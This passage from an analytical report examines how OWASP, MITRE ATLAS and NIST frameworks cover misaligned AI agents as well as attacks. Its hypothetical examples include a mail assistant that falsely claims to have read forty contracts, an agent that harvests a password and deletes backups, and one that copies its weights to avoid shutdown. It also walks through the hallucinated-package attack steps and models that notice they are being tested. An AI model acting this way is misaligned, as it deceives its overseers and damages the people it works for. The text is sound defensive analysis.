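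Grounding answers in sources works well for the question about notice. Once someone adds the amendment to the archive, the application can retrieve it and the assistant can quote the new notice period. Air Canada's case is similar, since a program can look up an airline's rules.

Grounding helps much less with the report on the forty contracts. The archive holds the contracts, but nothing in them shows whether the assistant opened them. A reviewer who follows OWASP's advice and checks the answer against trusted sources will find all three clauses where the assistant said they were, quoted accurately. That check won't reveal that the assistant falsely claimed to have read the other twenty-eight contracts.

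The evidence against that claim is in the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software writes. A developer could have a program compare the report with the log and reject the report if the numbers differ. OWASP's advice on automatic validation is broad enough to allow this, but a developer who follows it will probably check facts about the world, because all of its examples are about such facts. OWASP's closest item to misreporting is "Misrepresentation of Expertise", which covers models that give a false impression of understanding a subject. Its example is the health chatbots, whose errors were about medicine, not their own work.

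The 2026 definition covers the assistant's report, which was incomplete and misleading. Whether the new remedies would catch it depends on who does the checking. Infosecurity Magazine summarises one remedy as making sure the LLM verifies claims before acting. If the assistant verifies its own claim to have read forty contracts, it can repeat the claim. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that when agents touch production systems, verification has to happen outside the model. Mend.io goes further and argues that a checker from the same model family would miss the same errors as the model that wrote the output. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds for misreporting in particular, because two models with the same training may both have learned to accept a report that looks finished.

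Most of the other remedies also rely on the model to behave as intended. Retrieval puts the right passage in the prompt, but the model still has to use it faithfully. Fine-tuning could make misreporting rarer if the training examples favor honest accounts of unfinished work, or more common if they favor polish. Human review doesn't rely on the model's behavior, provided the reviewer checks the log as well as the answer.

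Even the log can't reveal every omission. If the assistant opens all forty contracts but leaves out an ambiguous clause it found in the last one, because explaining it would make the report look less tidy, the log still shows forty opened files and nothing wrong. To find this tendency, an evaluator would have to know the right answer in advance. They could plant ambiguous clauses in some contracts, damage a few files so that they won't open, and run the task several hundred times. They could then measure how often the assistant mentions the clauses and how often it admits that it couldn't read everything.

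## Rogue agents in the OWASP list for agentic applications

In October 2024, researchers at the security company Trend Micro searched the public frameworks for what they called rogue AI. They could link it to almost every entry on OWASP's then-current 2023 list. For example, prompt injection might cause it, and it might lead to leaked information. But they found no entry for misalignment itself, a word they used both for an AI that an attacker has compromised and for one that behaves in ways nobody intended.

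Trend Micro also objected that the list ignored causes, in particular whether anyone intended the harm. It preferred MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks that records whether a human or an AI caused each one, whether the cause was deliberate, and whether it came before or after deployment. Trend Micro acknowledged that OWASP did discuss intent in a separate governance checklist.

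Trend Micro divides rogue AI into three kinds: accidental rogues, which have no attacker behind them; subverted rogues, which are legitimate systems that an attacker has taken control of; and malicious rogues, which an attacker designed to do harm. Even this scheme barely covers training. When Trend Micro later set out the causes of excessive functionality, it attributed the accidental kind to misconfigured capabilities or guardrails, which are mistakes by whoever set up the system rather than something the model learned.

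### A second list, for agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with help from more than 100 experts. The project had already covered excessive agency, but its leaders wanted to cover agents in more depth.

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | an attacker redirects the agent, for instance with hidden instructions |
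| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | leaked credentials let an agent go beyond its scope |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | a plugin, model, dataset or other component is hostile or tampered with |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | crafted text ends up running as code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | planted content changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards |
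| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | someone forges or alters a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | one fault spreads across agents or workflows |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | people approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | an agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role |

Most of these risks are attacks, but the list's leaders introduced the tenth as a problem with the agent's own behavior. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and gave an incident with Replit's coding agent as the example. This entry appears to fill the gap that Trend Micro found.

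### Malicious, compromised or misaligned

The usual definition of a rogue agent is narrower than that introduction. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson from a code-security vendor, defines them as malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically among people or other agents. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also use "malicious" and "compromised". But TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* uses the phrase "compromised or misaligned", and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises the entry as "rogue agent misalignment".

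The choice of adjective determines whether the entry covers the mail assistant that sends out confidential files to get requests closed. The assistant is a central case under the wide wording but falls outside the narrow one, because nobody compromised it and "malicious" is an odd word for a habit of finishing work too quickly. The leaders' introduction favours the wide reading, but a security team that has only the short definition could easily settle on the narrow one.

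Snyk explains that the entry covers the loss of behavioural integrity once an agent has started to drift, not the intrusion that may have caused the drift. An agent has behavioural integrity if it still acts according to its declared goals and limits. Checking for this means asking whether the agent still behaves as the organisation authorised, whereas conventional security checks whether someone has permission to do something.

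Snyk's example is an agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's internal search. Indexer reads a planted document that looks like a memo from another team and recommends broad coverage and attention to which documents people open. The document contains no obvious instruction to misbehave. Indexer starts following links to files outside its approved folders, which its login allows, and scores rarely opened documents as less relevant. Few people open security advisories, so the advisories drop out of the search results. An incident team then misses a warning about an active threat, and investigators find no exploit or broken rule.

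An attacker planted that memo, but Indexer would have buried the same advisories if a well-meaning colleague had written it. This is a good reason to define the risk by what the agent does rather than by what started it. The rogue agents entry does so, which is its biggest improvement on the older list.

However, the emphasis on drift makes it easy to overlook agents whose behaviour was wrong from the start. The mail assistant has closed requests by the quickest route since the firm deployed it, so a team watching for changes in its behaviour would find none.

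*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) offers a more exact definition. It defines task drift as an agent changing its governing objective without permission from an authenticated source, and agentic misalignment as task drift in which the agent came up with the new objective itself. A coding agent that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server to avoid shutdown is misaligned in this sense. One that updates a related security library while fixing a login bug has only refined its task. The distinction is useful, but like the previous definition, it misses agents that keep their objective and pursue it in a way nobody wanted.

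### Which patterns need an attacker

OWASP groups rogue behaviour into four patterns, and they differ in how much they depend on an attacker.

Goal drift and scheming don't require an attacker. In scheming, an agent appears to comply while pursuing a hidden goal. A planted document can start this, but so could conflicting instructions from the agent's owners or a tendency the agent learned in training.

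Workflow hijacking usually involves an attacker, and SecureFlag describes it as rerouting approvals or payments to serve the attacker's goals. A milder version, as with Indexer, could happen by accident when other agents come to rely on one agent's output until that agent effectively controls decisions nobody assigned to it. For instance, a compliance agent used Indexer's results to certify that the company had covered all its data.

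Collusion and self-replication can happen with or without an attacker. In SecureFlag's scenario, a compromised agent has access to the interface that creates new servers and agents, and it copies itself to keep running. Trend Micro describes how self-replication could also happen without an attacker, when an agent splits its task into subproblems and hands each to a new agent with the same budget and authority as its own. Each new agent can do the same, and the system spreads like a worm while trying to solve the original problem.

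Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is the pattern least connected to attackers. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* describes an agent that is told to cut costs and deletes a company's production backups because that is the most effective way to save money. This can happen without anyone hijacking the agent or feeding it a false document, because its objective didn't include keeping the backups.

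This scenario is also the best evidence that the entry covers uncompromised models, regardless of the definition's wording. But the same label can apply to very different events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, matches 451 incidents to the ten agentic entries. Its rule for rogue agents includes agents that an adversary operates, so a criminal's agent that does what the criminal wants could get the same code as the backup-deleting agent. More than three quarters of the incidents have more than one code. The registry works well as an index, its intended use, but the number of incidents under ASI10 doesn't measure how common misalignment is.

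### What the safeguards would do about the missing backups

SecureFlag lists eight safeguards against rogue agents. The cost-cutting agent is a fair test of them because no attacker is involved and its assigned task is legitimate.

Signed logs that nobody can alter, including the agents, would record every deletion, tool call and message to another agent. The company could use them afterwards to find out which agent deleted the backups and when. The logs wouldn't stop the deletion, and they would alert the company only if someone was reading them.

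Isolation might have prevented it. The company can run the agent in a sandbox, limit which other agents it may contact, and give it access only to the systems it needs. If those systems don't include the backup store, the backups are safe. But old backups are a sensible place to look for savings, so the agent may well need access to the backup store to do its job.

Behavioural monitoring looks for unusual patterns, such as calls to a tool the agent rarely uses or repeated transfers out of the company. A sudden mass deletion would probably stand out, but an agent that had deleted a few backups every night since launch would look normal because those deletions would be part of the baseline.

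SecureFlag also recommends watchdog agents that check on their peers and spot collusion. Snyk points out that watchdogs can drift like any other agent, and recommends giving them a narrower task, simpler reasoning and no power except to raise an alert. This limits the harm a bad watchdog can do but doesn't improve its judgement. A watchdog that runs on the same model as the cost-cutting agent might also classify unused backups as waste.

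Kill switches, credential revocation and quarantine stop an agent that someone already suspects. They don't prevent damage done before then, so speed is important. Snyk compares the problem to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update left old code running on one server. There was no attacker, and every trade was technically valid. Losses averaged nearly $10 million a minute, and at that rate even a prompt human response is expensive. Snyk adds that quarantine should preserve the agent's memory, recent tool calls and working context, since investigators need them to tell whether the agent drifted or was compromised.

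Identity attestation gives each agent a cryptographic identity and keeps verifying it. This catches an agent that joins the system by impersonating a trusted one. The cost-cutting agent would pass every check because its identity is genuine.

A behavioural manifest is more promising. This signed file lists the agent's goals, its permitted tools and the data it may access, and the surrounding software checks each action against the file before allowing it. A manifest that let the agent delete temporary files but not the latest backups would have saved the backups, but its author would have had to think of protecting them. Snyk concedes that writing intentions down in this form is still closer to research than to a mature standard. Some intentions are also hard to write as rules. Indexer's manifest can permit it to score documents for relevance, but can't easily define which pattern of scores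 would be harmful.

The agent's credentials expire after each run, and it never holds the long-lived keys, so an agent that copied itself elsewhere would soon lose access. However, the agent could still delete the backups within a single run, before its credentials expire.

The last safeguard is recovery, in which the company restores the agent from a trusted baseline, verifies its identity and components again, and has a person approve its return to use. This makes sense after a break-in or a poisoned memory, because the baseline predates the damage. If the agent deleted the backups because of how its developer trained it, restoring the baseline would bring back the same problem, because the baseline has the same training.

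### Testing before launch

Neither SecureFlag nor Snyk lists behavioural evaluation before deployment as a safeguard, and neither recommends changing the model's training. Snyk comes closest with behavioural attestation, where the organisation periodically verifies that an agent is still working within its declared scope. It also suggests auditing how an agent's output affects everyone else. In Indexer's case, the company would regularly search for documents it knows are important and check whether they still turn up.

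That search is useful because it compares an agent with what the company wants, whereas most monitoring compares the agent with its own past. It would therefore expose a bad tendency that Indexer had from the start. A company could also run the same test before launch, but Snyk presents it as a check on agents already in service.

OWASP's wider work on agents includes some behavioural testing. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists staged rollouts with differential behavioural tests, which compare how versions behave, as protection against poisoned tool registries and altered models. These tests would show that a new version deletes more backups than the old one, but they would show no difference if both versions deleted them equally often.

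The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a reasonable case for concentrating on agents already in use. It argues that evaluation before deployment can't be the main means of control, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, its Mythos Preview model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. The figure was higher in the scenarios that matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown. The institute prefers staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, which are close to OWASP's safeguards for rogue agents.

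This is a strong objection to trusting a clean test result, but a much weaker one to running the test. If a model deletes fake backups during an evaluation, its developer learns something useful without losing real ones.

### Components, actors and what falls between them

OWASP now has two lists that could apply to the same product. Invicti reports that OWASP first distinguished their scopes in the 2026 LLM list. The LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that takes actions, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems.

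Guides disagree about whether to keep using OWASP's list for LLM applications once the model starts to act. Mend.io says readers are meant to move to the agentic list at that point. Invicti says they need both lists, which is also OWASP's advice and the safer course. The agentic list lacks the misinformation entry, which best fits an agent's false report that it read forty contracts. A team using only the agentic list would have to treat the report as a rogue agent's deception, or as an abuse of trust if somebody approved something because of it.

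Using both lists still leaves a gap. Suppose a model only summarises contracts, and an application displays the summaries. During training, people gave higher ratings to tidy summaries, so the model tends to leave out awkward clauses. The misinformation entry covers the incomplete summaries but not the learned preference behind them. The rogue agents entry comes closer to covering that preference, but it belongs to the list for agentic applications, and this model is a component rather than an agent.

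A year later the firm lets the same model email its summaries to clients and remember earlier conversations. Because it can now act, it could count as a rogue agent, though the model hasn't changed and still leaves things out. OWASP has some reason to wait until a model can act, since it can then do more harm. But the firm could have found the habit at less risk while only its own staff read the summaries.

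Both lists cover training that an attacker has interfered with. The LLM list has an entry for poisoned data and models, and the agentic supply chain entry includes tampered models and datasets. Neither list has an equivalent entry for a developer who rewarded the wrong thing by mistake. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the two lists have "minimal lifecycle coverage". Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the criticism seems right.

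### Hijacked goals, misplaced trust and rogue agents

The rogue agents entry can apply without an attacker, which answers the first of the four questions. Agent Goal Hijack requires an attacker, at least as auditors would apply it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording an agent's run as a graph that links its goals, context, reasoning and actions, and gives a rule for detecting a hijack. The agent's goal must differ from the original request, and an auditor must be able to trace the difference to untrusted input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent. The agent's later decisions must also follow from the altered goal.

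When the auditor applies the rule to the mail assistant, they find a goal that nobody requested (close the request by any means) and actions that follow from it. Tracing the goal back, they find only a client's ordinary email, so they are right not to report a hijack. The case is a candidate for the rogue agents entry, although an incomplete record or a plain error could produce the same result.

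Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is harder to classify. Palo Alto Networks describes attackers who exploit people's excessive trust in an agent through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe confident, polished explanations that led operators to approve harmful actions, but mention no attacker. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that agents can manipulate people as effectively as people manipulate machines. If the entry doesn't require an attacker, it covers a mail assistant that has learned which wording gets a message approved. That would be serious because it undermines the human approval that OWASP recommends as a safeguard against excessive agency. But the entry attributes the weakness to people who trust too easily, so it gives developers little reason to investigate how the agent learned to be persuasive.

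The rogue agents entry addresses the second question, about causes inside the model, better than either of these or excessive agency, because it includes reward hacking, which is a fault in what the agent is trying to achieve. But its safeguards do very little about that fault, since they detect, confine or restart the agent without changing its objective. The entry answers the third question only partially at most, because its behavioural checks come after launch.

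On the fourth question, most of the safeguards still work if the agent does not cooperate. Sandboxes, expiring credentials and manifests that other software enforces don't rely on the agent's good behaviour. Periodic behavioural checks rely on it to some extent, because an agent that recognises a check may behave better during it. SecureFlag lists resistance to shutdown among the possible effects of a rogue agent, so the kill switch has to be somewhere the agent has no permission to access. For the cost-cutting agent, that means putting the switch in a different account from the one the agent uses to switch off servers.

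## How MITRE ATLAS records attacks, and what it does with model errors

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. Both are matrices in which each column is a tactic, with the techniques for achieving it listed underneath. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a security training site, 14 of ATLAS's tactics come from ATT&CK and MITRE added two for AI. The added tactics are AI Model Access, which covers gaining access to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

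The July version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique. For example, hiding instructions in a web page is a sub-technique of prompt injection. The catalogue also has mitigations, which are defences that MITRE links to the techniques they counter, and case studies, which describe an incident or a demonstration as a series of techniques.

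Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label, which grades the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) calls a technique feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 version, 45 of the 101 techniques are realized, 51 are demonstrated and five are feasible, so MITRE doesn't claim that a real attacker has used more than half of them.

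### An invented package, step by step

One ATLAS case study begins with a model error. Python programmers install ready-made packages from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can upload one. Researchers found that ChatGPT recommended a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. MITRE maps an attack based on this error to six tactics.

1. AI Model Access: the attacker needs a model to question, and a public chatbot will do.
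2. Discovery: the attacker asks for software recommendations and notes which of the suggested packages don't exist.
3. Resource Development: the attacker uploads a malicious package to PyPI under one of the invented names. The researchers uploaded an empty one so that they could count downloads.
4. Initial Access: other users ask similar questions, get the same invented name and download the package. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, gives the researchers' count as more than 30,000 downloads.
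5. Execution: the package's code runs on the user's machine.
6. Impact: the user or the user's employer suffers whatever harm the attacker had in mind.

Some of those downloads were probably automatic, since programs also fetch packages from PyPI. The number may still help explain why an attacker would try this. The model has already recommended the package, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it.

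MITRE has a technique for each of the two unusual steps. Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062) covers asking models for packages, commands, web addresses, organisations or email addresses and noting which ones aren't real. Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060) covers creating the made-up entity. Both came out of the project described in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group that works with companies. Different models can produce the same made-up name, so an attacker can question one model and attack the users of another. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same trick with web domains. The attacker asks realistic questions about a brand, lists the non-existent domains in the model's answers, and registers the most valuable ones before defenders react.

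The huggingface-cli case involved no actual attack. MITRE could record it because an attack was possible, and it describes the malicious upload as something an adversary "could" do. Another case study from the 2024 project involved real attackers, whose identity MITRE doesn't know. For seven months they exploited a flaw in Ray, a tool for spreading AI workloads over many machines, and stole data and computing power at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. A case study therefore doesn't require actual harm or a known culprit, but it does require at least a possible attacker.

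### The same error with nobody to exploit it

If no one uploads the package, a programmer who follows the model's advice finds that the name doesn't exist on PyPI and loses ten minutes. If the model instead recommends a real package that its maintainers abandoned years ago, and the programmer builds a payroll system on it, the result could be far more trouble. ATLAS has no category for either mistake, because no adversary exploited it. OWASP's misinformation entry would cover the bad recommendation.

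Five entries in the July 2026 version of ATLAS mention hallucinations, always as something an attacker can use. The entry on querying a model through its API groups hallucinations with jailbreaks, as vulnerabilities that an attacker can find in one model and exploit in every application built on it.

That view of the problem also affects what counts as a fix. A company could stop the attack by registering or blocking the invented name, but the model would go on inventing names, including ones no one has thought of registering. PromptRiskDB links four mitigations to discovering hallucinations but none to *Publish Hallucinated Entities*. The absence is understandable, since the publishing happens on a registry the victim doesn't control.

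### An adversary in every entry

The descriptions of all 16 tactics open with "The adversary is", and all 101 techniques involve something that an adversary does or wants. The descriptions of two sub-techniques, Reputational Harm and Societal Harm, don't mention an adversary, and MITRE's example of societal harm, children seeing vulgar content, could easily happen without one. But both belong to the External Harms technique, whose description starts with adversaries abusing their access to a victim's system.

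As a result, several entries describe things that a model can also do unprompted.

| What the model or agent does | Cause in the ATLAS entry | Possible cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| gives a made-up citation | an adversary manipulates the answer so that it looks trustworthy | the model fills a gap in its knowledge |
| destroys a company's data | an adversary invokes the agent's tools | the agent deletes backups to cut costs |
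| wastes money by delegating tasks to itself | an adversary's text pushes it into a loop | the agent keeps splitting up a hard problem |
| doesn't tell the user what it did | an adversary instructs it not to | training rewarded reports that looked complete |
| has an unsafe tendency from training | an adversary tampered with the data or the feedback | the developer rewarded the wrong thing |

An analyst who tags the cost-cutting agent's deletions as Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) wrongly attributes them to an intruder, and colleagues may waste days looking for one. If the analyst leaves the incident untagged, it won't appear in any count that the company bases on ATLAS.

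The training example comes closest to misalignment. MITRE recognises that bad feedback can leave a model with unsafe behaviour that lasts after the feedback stops. The mail assistant that learned to close requests by the quickest route has the same kind of fault, but its own developer introduced it by accident. ATLAS covers such faults only when they result from sabotage.

ATLAS mentions alignment in its entry on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model override its "safety/alignment behaviors". The entry describes alignment as a barrier that an attacker gets past. That description fits a model that behaves well until somebody interferes with it, but defenders can't use it for a model that was poorly aligned from the start.

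Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), which MITRE created in January 2026, comes closest to an exception. An adversary launches an agent inside the victim's systems and lets it work out how to reach the adversary's goals. MITRE adds that this "also represents a loss of control for the adversary", so ATLAS does include the risk that an owner loses control of an agent, but only when the owner is the attacker.

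None of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques describes an ordinary company's agent doing harm on its own. Mitigations and case studies can't easily cover such harm either, because MITRE ties both to techniques. A case study's narrative could mention an agent's own bad decision, but MITRE could place that decision in the matrix only by using an adversary's technique.

### How agents entered the catalogue

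ATLAS has grown quickly since autumn 2025, and agents account for much of the growth.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 |
| 2026.07, July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The November figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. For May, CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques, while EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170. The two counts agree if EC-Council's total includes about 69 sub-techniques. The number of case studies rose from 33 in September 2025 to 57 in May 2026.

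In autumn 2025, MITRE and Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, added the first large group of agent entries, which contained 14 techniques and sub-techniques. They include planting instructions in an agent's memory that affect later conversations, changing its configuration file, and finding out which events trigger it. Others cover collecting passwords from documents that the agent can search, and using its tools to send data out. This last technique, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, now exactly matches the case of the mail assistant that forwards a contract because of a hidden instruction.

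In the first update of 2026, Zenity contributed more techniques, including the one for destroying data through an agent's tools. Another, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages that lure an agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code. Zenity also contributed a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, where they looked like normal AI traffic.

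In February 2026 MITRE announced an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped incidents to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, techniques that adversaries depend on. Blocking a chokepoint should disrupt many attacks. At the end of January, MITRE had added several techniques to ATLAS that fit such agents well. One covers using a victim's agent to fetch and carry out an attacker's commands, and another covers escaping from a sandbox, for instance by changing the agent's settings so that it no longer asks for confirmation.

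Sundar's announcement presents OpenClaw's independence as a source of new routes for exploits. That independence could equally have raised the question of what OpenClaw might do wrong without an attacker.

The April 2026 updates to ATLAS completed a phase of Secure AI, a project MITRE began with industry in 2024. The whole phase added 45 or more techniques and sub-techniques, and Cunningham and Dotter also count more than ten new mitigations. They report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity. By July, twelve of the 101 techniques applied only to agents. Each is a way to attack or misuse an agent, or to learn something useful for doing so.

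### Cisco's criticism and the case for a narrow catalogue

In December 2025, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* criticised ATLAS for not prescribing controls and for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. It also found gaps in ATLAS's coverage of content safety (harmful or misleading output), attacks that combine text with images or sound, and the way agents work together.

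Some of these criticisms are weak. ATLAS already had 32 mitigations in November 2025, by Vectra AI's count, so the complaint about controls is right only in that MITRE can't oblige anyone to adopt them. Cisco's comparison table also gives ATLAS a flat "No" for coverage of multiple agents and tools, although MITRE and Zenity had published their agent techniques that autumn. The complaint about agents working together is stronger, because even the July 2026 version of ATLAS has no technique devoted to forging or altering messages between agents. OWASP's agentic list has a separate entry for this.

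ATLAS leaves out misaligned behaviour such as specification gaming because it involves no adversary. ATLAS does record documented attacks, but a lack of evidence doesn't explain the omission. MITRE accepts a technique as feasible if it has worked in a research setting, and researchers can demonstrate specification gaming in a laboratory as readily as an attack.

Cisco is right about content safety, since ATLAS deals with societal harm in a single sentence. Cisco's own framework covers a wider range of harms but still assumes that someone is behind them. It lists 25 categories of harmful content, one of which is hallucinations and misinformation, but it arranges everything under objectives, which it defines as the goals "driving adversarial activity". Formally, then, the framework classes a hallucination as something an attacker wants to bring about. It also places rogue agents under a technique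 called Agent Injection.

A good reply to Cisco is that a catalogue of attacks is useful because it is narrow. Thoughtworks likes ATLAS partly because it is more focused than ATT&CK, and suggests using it for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack its system. Defenders can also rehearse a well-defined technique. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that replay a prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of models, which is possible because the attack has known steps. A model's tendency to close requests too quickly has no steps to replay, so finding it takes a behavioural evaluation. Adding such tendencies to the ATLAS matrix could easily make it less useful for threat modelling and rehearsing attacks.

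This is a convincing defence of ATLAS, but it doesn't justify a company relying on ATLAS alone. Zenity suggests that organisations can judge their AI security partly by the share of relevant ATLAS techniques they monitor. A company could reach 100% on that measure without checking how its agents behave when nobody is attacking them. Zenity seems aware of this, because it also tells security leaders to ask what happens if an agent "behaves unexpectedly, or maliciously", which ATLAS can help answer only if an attacker is responsible.

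### The model as the adversary

MITRE could keep the format of ATLAS and still cover misalignment by treating the model as the adversary. To test this, suppose that the cost-cutting agent isn't allowed to delete backups. It finds an administrator's password in the company's document store, logs in with it and deletes the backups anyway.

ATLAS can be used to describe actions whether or not there is an attacker. Three of its entries fit these events well if "adversary" is replaced with "agent": AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, Valid Accounts, and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. A team already watching for agents that collect passwords might have caught this one before it reached the backups.

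Each tactic gives the adversary's purpose, and under Impact that purpose is to manipulate, disrupt or destroy. But the agent was trying to lower the storage bill, as the company had asked. If it had deleted the backups because it mistook them for duplicates, there would have been even less of a purpose to record. An investigator who relied on the tactic would look for a motive for sabotage, though it would be more useful to find that the agent's objective didn't include keeping backups. An agent secretly pursuing its own goal would fit the matrix better, but a company will seldom know about such a goal when it writes up the incident.

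Attribution is harder still. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 182 groups of attackers in the October version of ATT&CK. Defenders can use a group's past behaviour to guess what it will do next. In this case, it isn't clear what would take the group's place. The same model may be running in thousands of companies and doing useful work in nearly all of them. The harm came from combining it with a particular instruction and a carelessly stored password.

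An investigator would also have to rule out hidden instructions, poisoned memory and tampered tools before attributing an error to the model. This is difficult because an agent's report that nothing went wrong is weak evidence. MITRE warns that adversaries may tell an agent not to report what it does.

The maturity labels would also need to change, because a technique is labeled "realized" when a threat actor uses it in a real incident. Unless MITRE counted models as threat actors, cases of agents deleting their owners' backups would not add to the evidence for the technique, however many there were.

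Finally, attacks and model errors differ in the order of their steps. An intruder has to get in before doing damage, which gives defenders several chances to notice. The steps needn't follow the columns of the matrix from left to right, and they don't in the huggingface-cli case, but defenders can still stop the attack by blocking one of them. By contrast, the company gave the cost-cutting agent its access on the first day, though the agent's search for passwords did provide a warning. The mail assistant that sent a client the owner's notes on price gave no warning, because the whole event was one ordinary email. The steps that led up to it were a badly chosen reward in training and a decision to deploy the assistant without testing it, and neither belongs to any ATLAS tactic.

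Security teams have long had to deal with dishonest employees, who also start with inside access. A company can replace such an employee with someone who has different habits, but a fresh copy of the mail assistant would have the same habits as the original.

### Borrowing the attacker's test

ATLAS fails the first of the four questions because no entry can apply without at least a possible attacker. It is more specific about causes inside the model than OWASP's entry on excessive agency, covering altered weights, poisoned training data, corrupted feedback and hallucination. A developer could use those entries as a list of places where training can go wrong by ignoring their assumptions about who caused the fault.

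One of the techniques describes a behavioural evaluation, although none of them recommends it to defenders. To discover a model's hallucinations, an attacker asks it ordinary questions, records the answers and checks which of the recommended packages exist. A company choosing a coding assistant could do the same with several models, using a few hundred questions that its own programmers have asked, and pick the one that recommends the fewest nonexistent packages.

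How well an ATLAS mitigation handles risks from the model itself depends on what it restricts. MITRE advises companies to publish less about their AI systems and to reduce the detail in their predictive models' outputs. Both measures limit what outsiders can learn, so they have no effect on what the model does by itself. Restricting actions is more dependable. If a company's machines can install only packages from an approved list, a programmer who tries to install an unlisted package such as huggingface-cli gets an error message, regardless of who uploaded it or why the model suggested it.

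## How NIST turns SP 800-53 controls into overlays for AI systems

SP 800-53 contains hundreds of ordinary security controls, like a rule that lets company machines install only approved packages. NIST groups them into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and SI for system and information integrity. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a base control. For example, SI-10 covers checking a system's inputs, and SI-10(3) adds a requirement about how the system behaves when those inputs are invalid.

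Each control has a requirement that the organisation must meet. Many requirements contain parameters, blanks that the organisation fills in, such as how often it will scan for weaknesses. A discussion explains the requirement without adding to it.

Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes three selections of controls called baselines. They are for systems where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do limited, serious or severe harm, respectively. NIST's work on AI starts from the middle one, the moderate baseline.

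An overlay adjusts a control baseline for a particular technology or use. NIST has already written overlays for industrial control systems and for email. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that overlay writers can add, change or remove controls and fill in parameters. They can also rewrite the discussion that accompanies each control, and nearly all the AI work so far has gone into that part. NIST's annotated outline from January 2026 gives eleven example controls for predictive AI. All eleven have new discussion text, but only one has a new parameter and none has a new requirement. At this stage, the AI overlay is mostly advice on how to apply existing controls to models and training data.

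### Five use cases and five planned reports

NIST opened the project with a concept paper on August 14, 2025, under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed the project COSIS on October 20, 2026, but earlier documents still use the old name.

The project has five use cases. The generative AI use case covers assistants that summarise and analyse material for an organisation's own staff. The predictive AI use case covers systems that estimate outcomes from past data, for example to screen job applicants. One of the concept paper's examples for agents is an office assistant that creates calendar entries, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

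NIST also plans five reports. One explains the method and another covers both agent use cases, so the reports don't match the use cases one for one.

| Planned report | Subject | Draft text published |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | overview and method | partial outline, January 2026 |
| NISTIR 8605A | using and fine-tuning predictive AI | partial outline, January 2026 |
| NISTIR 8605B | adapting and using generative AI | none |
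| NISTIR 8605C | security controls for AI developers | none |
| NISTIR 8605D | using agents, single and multiple | none |

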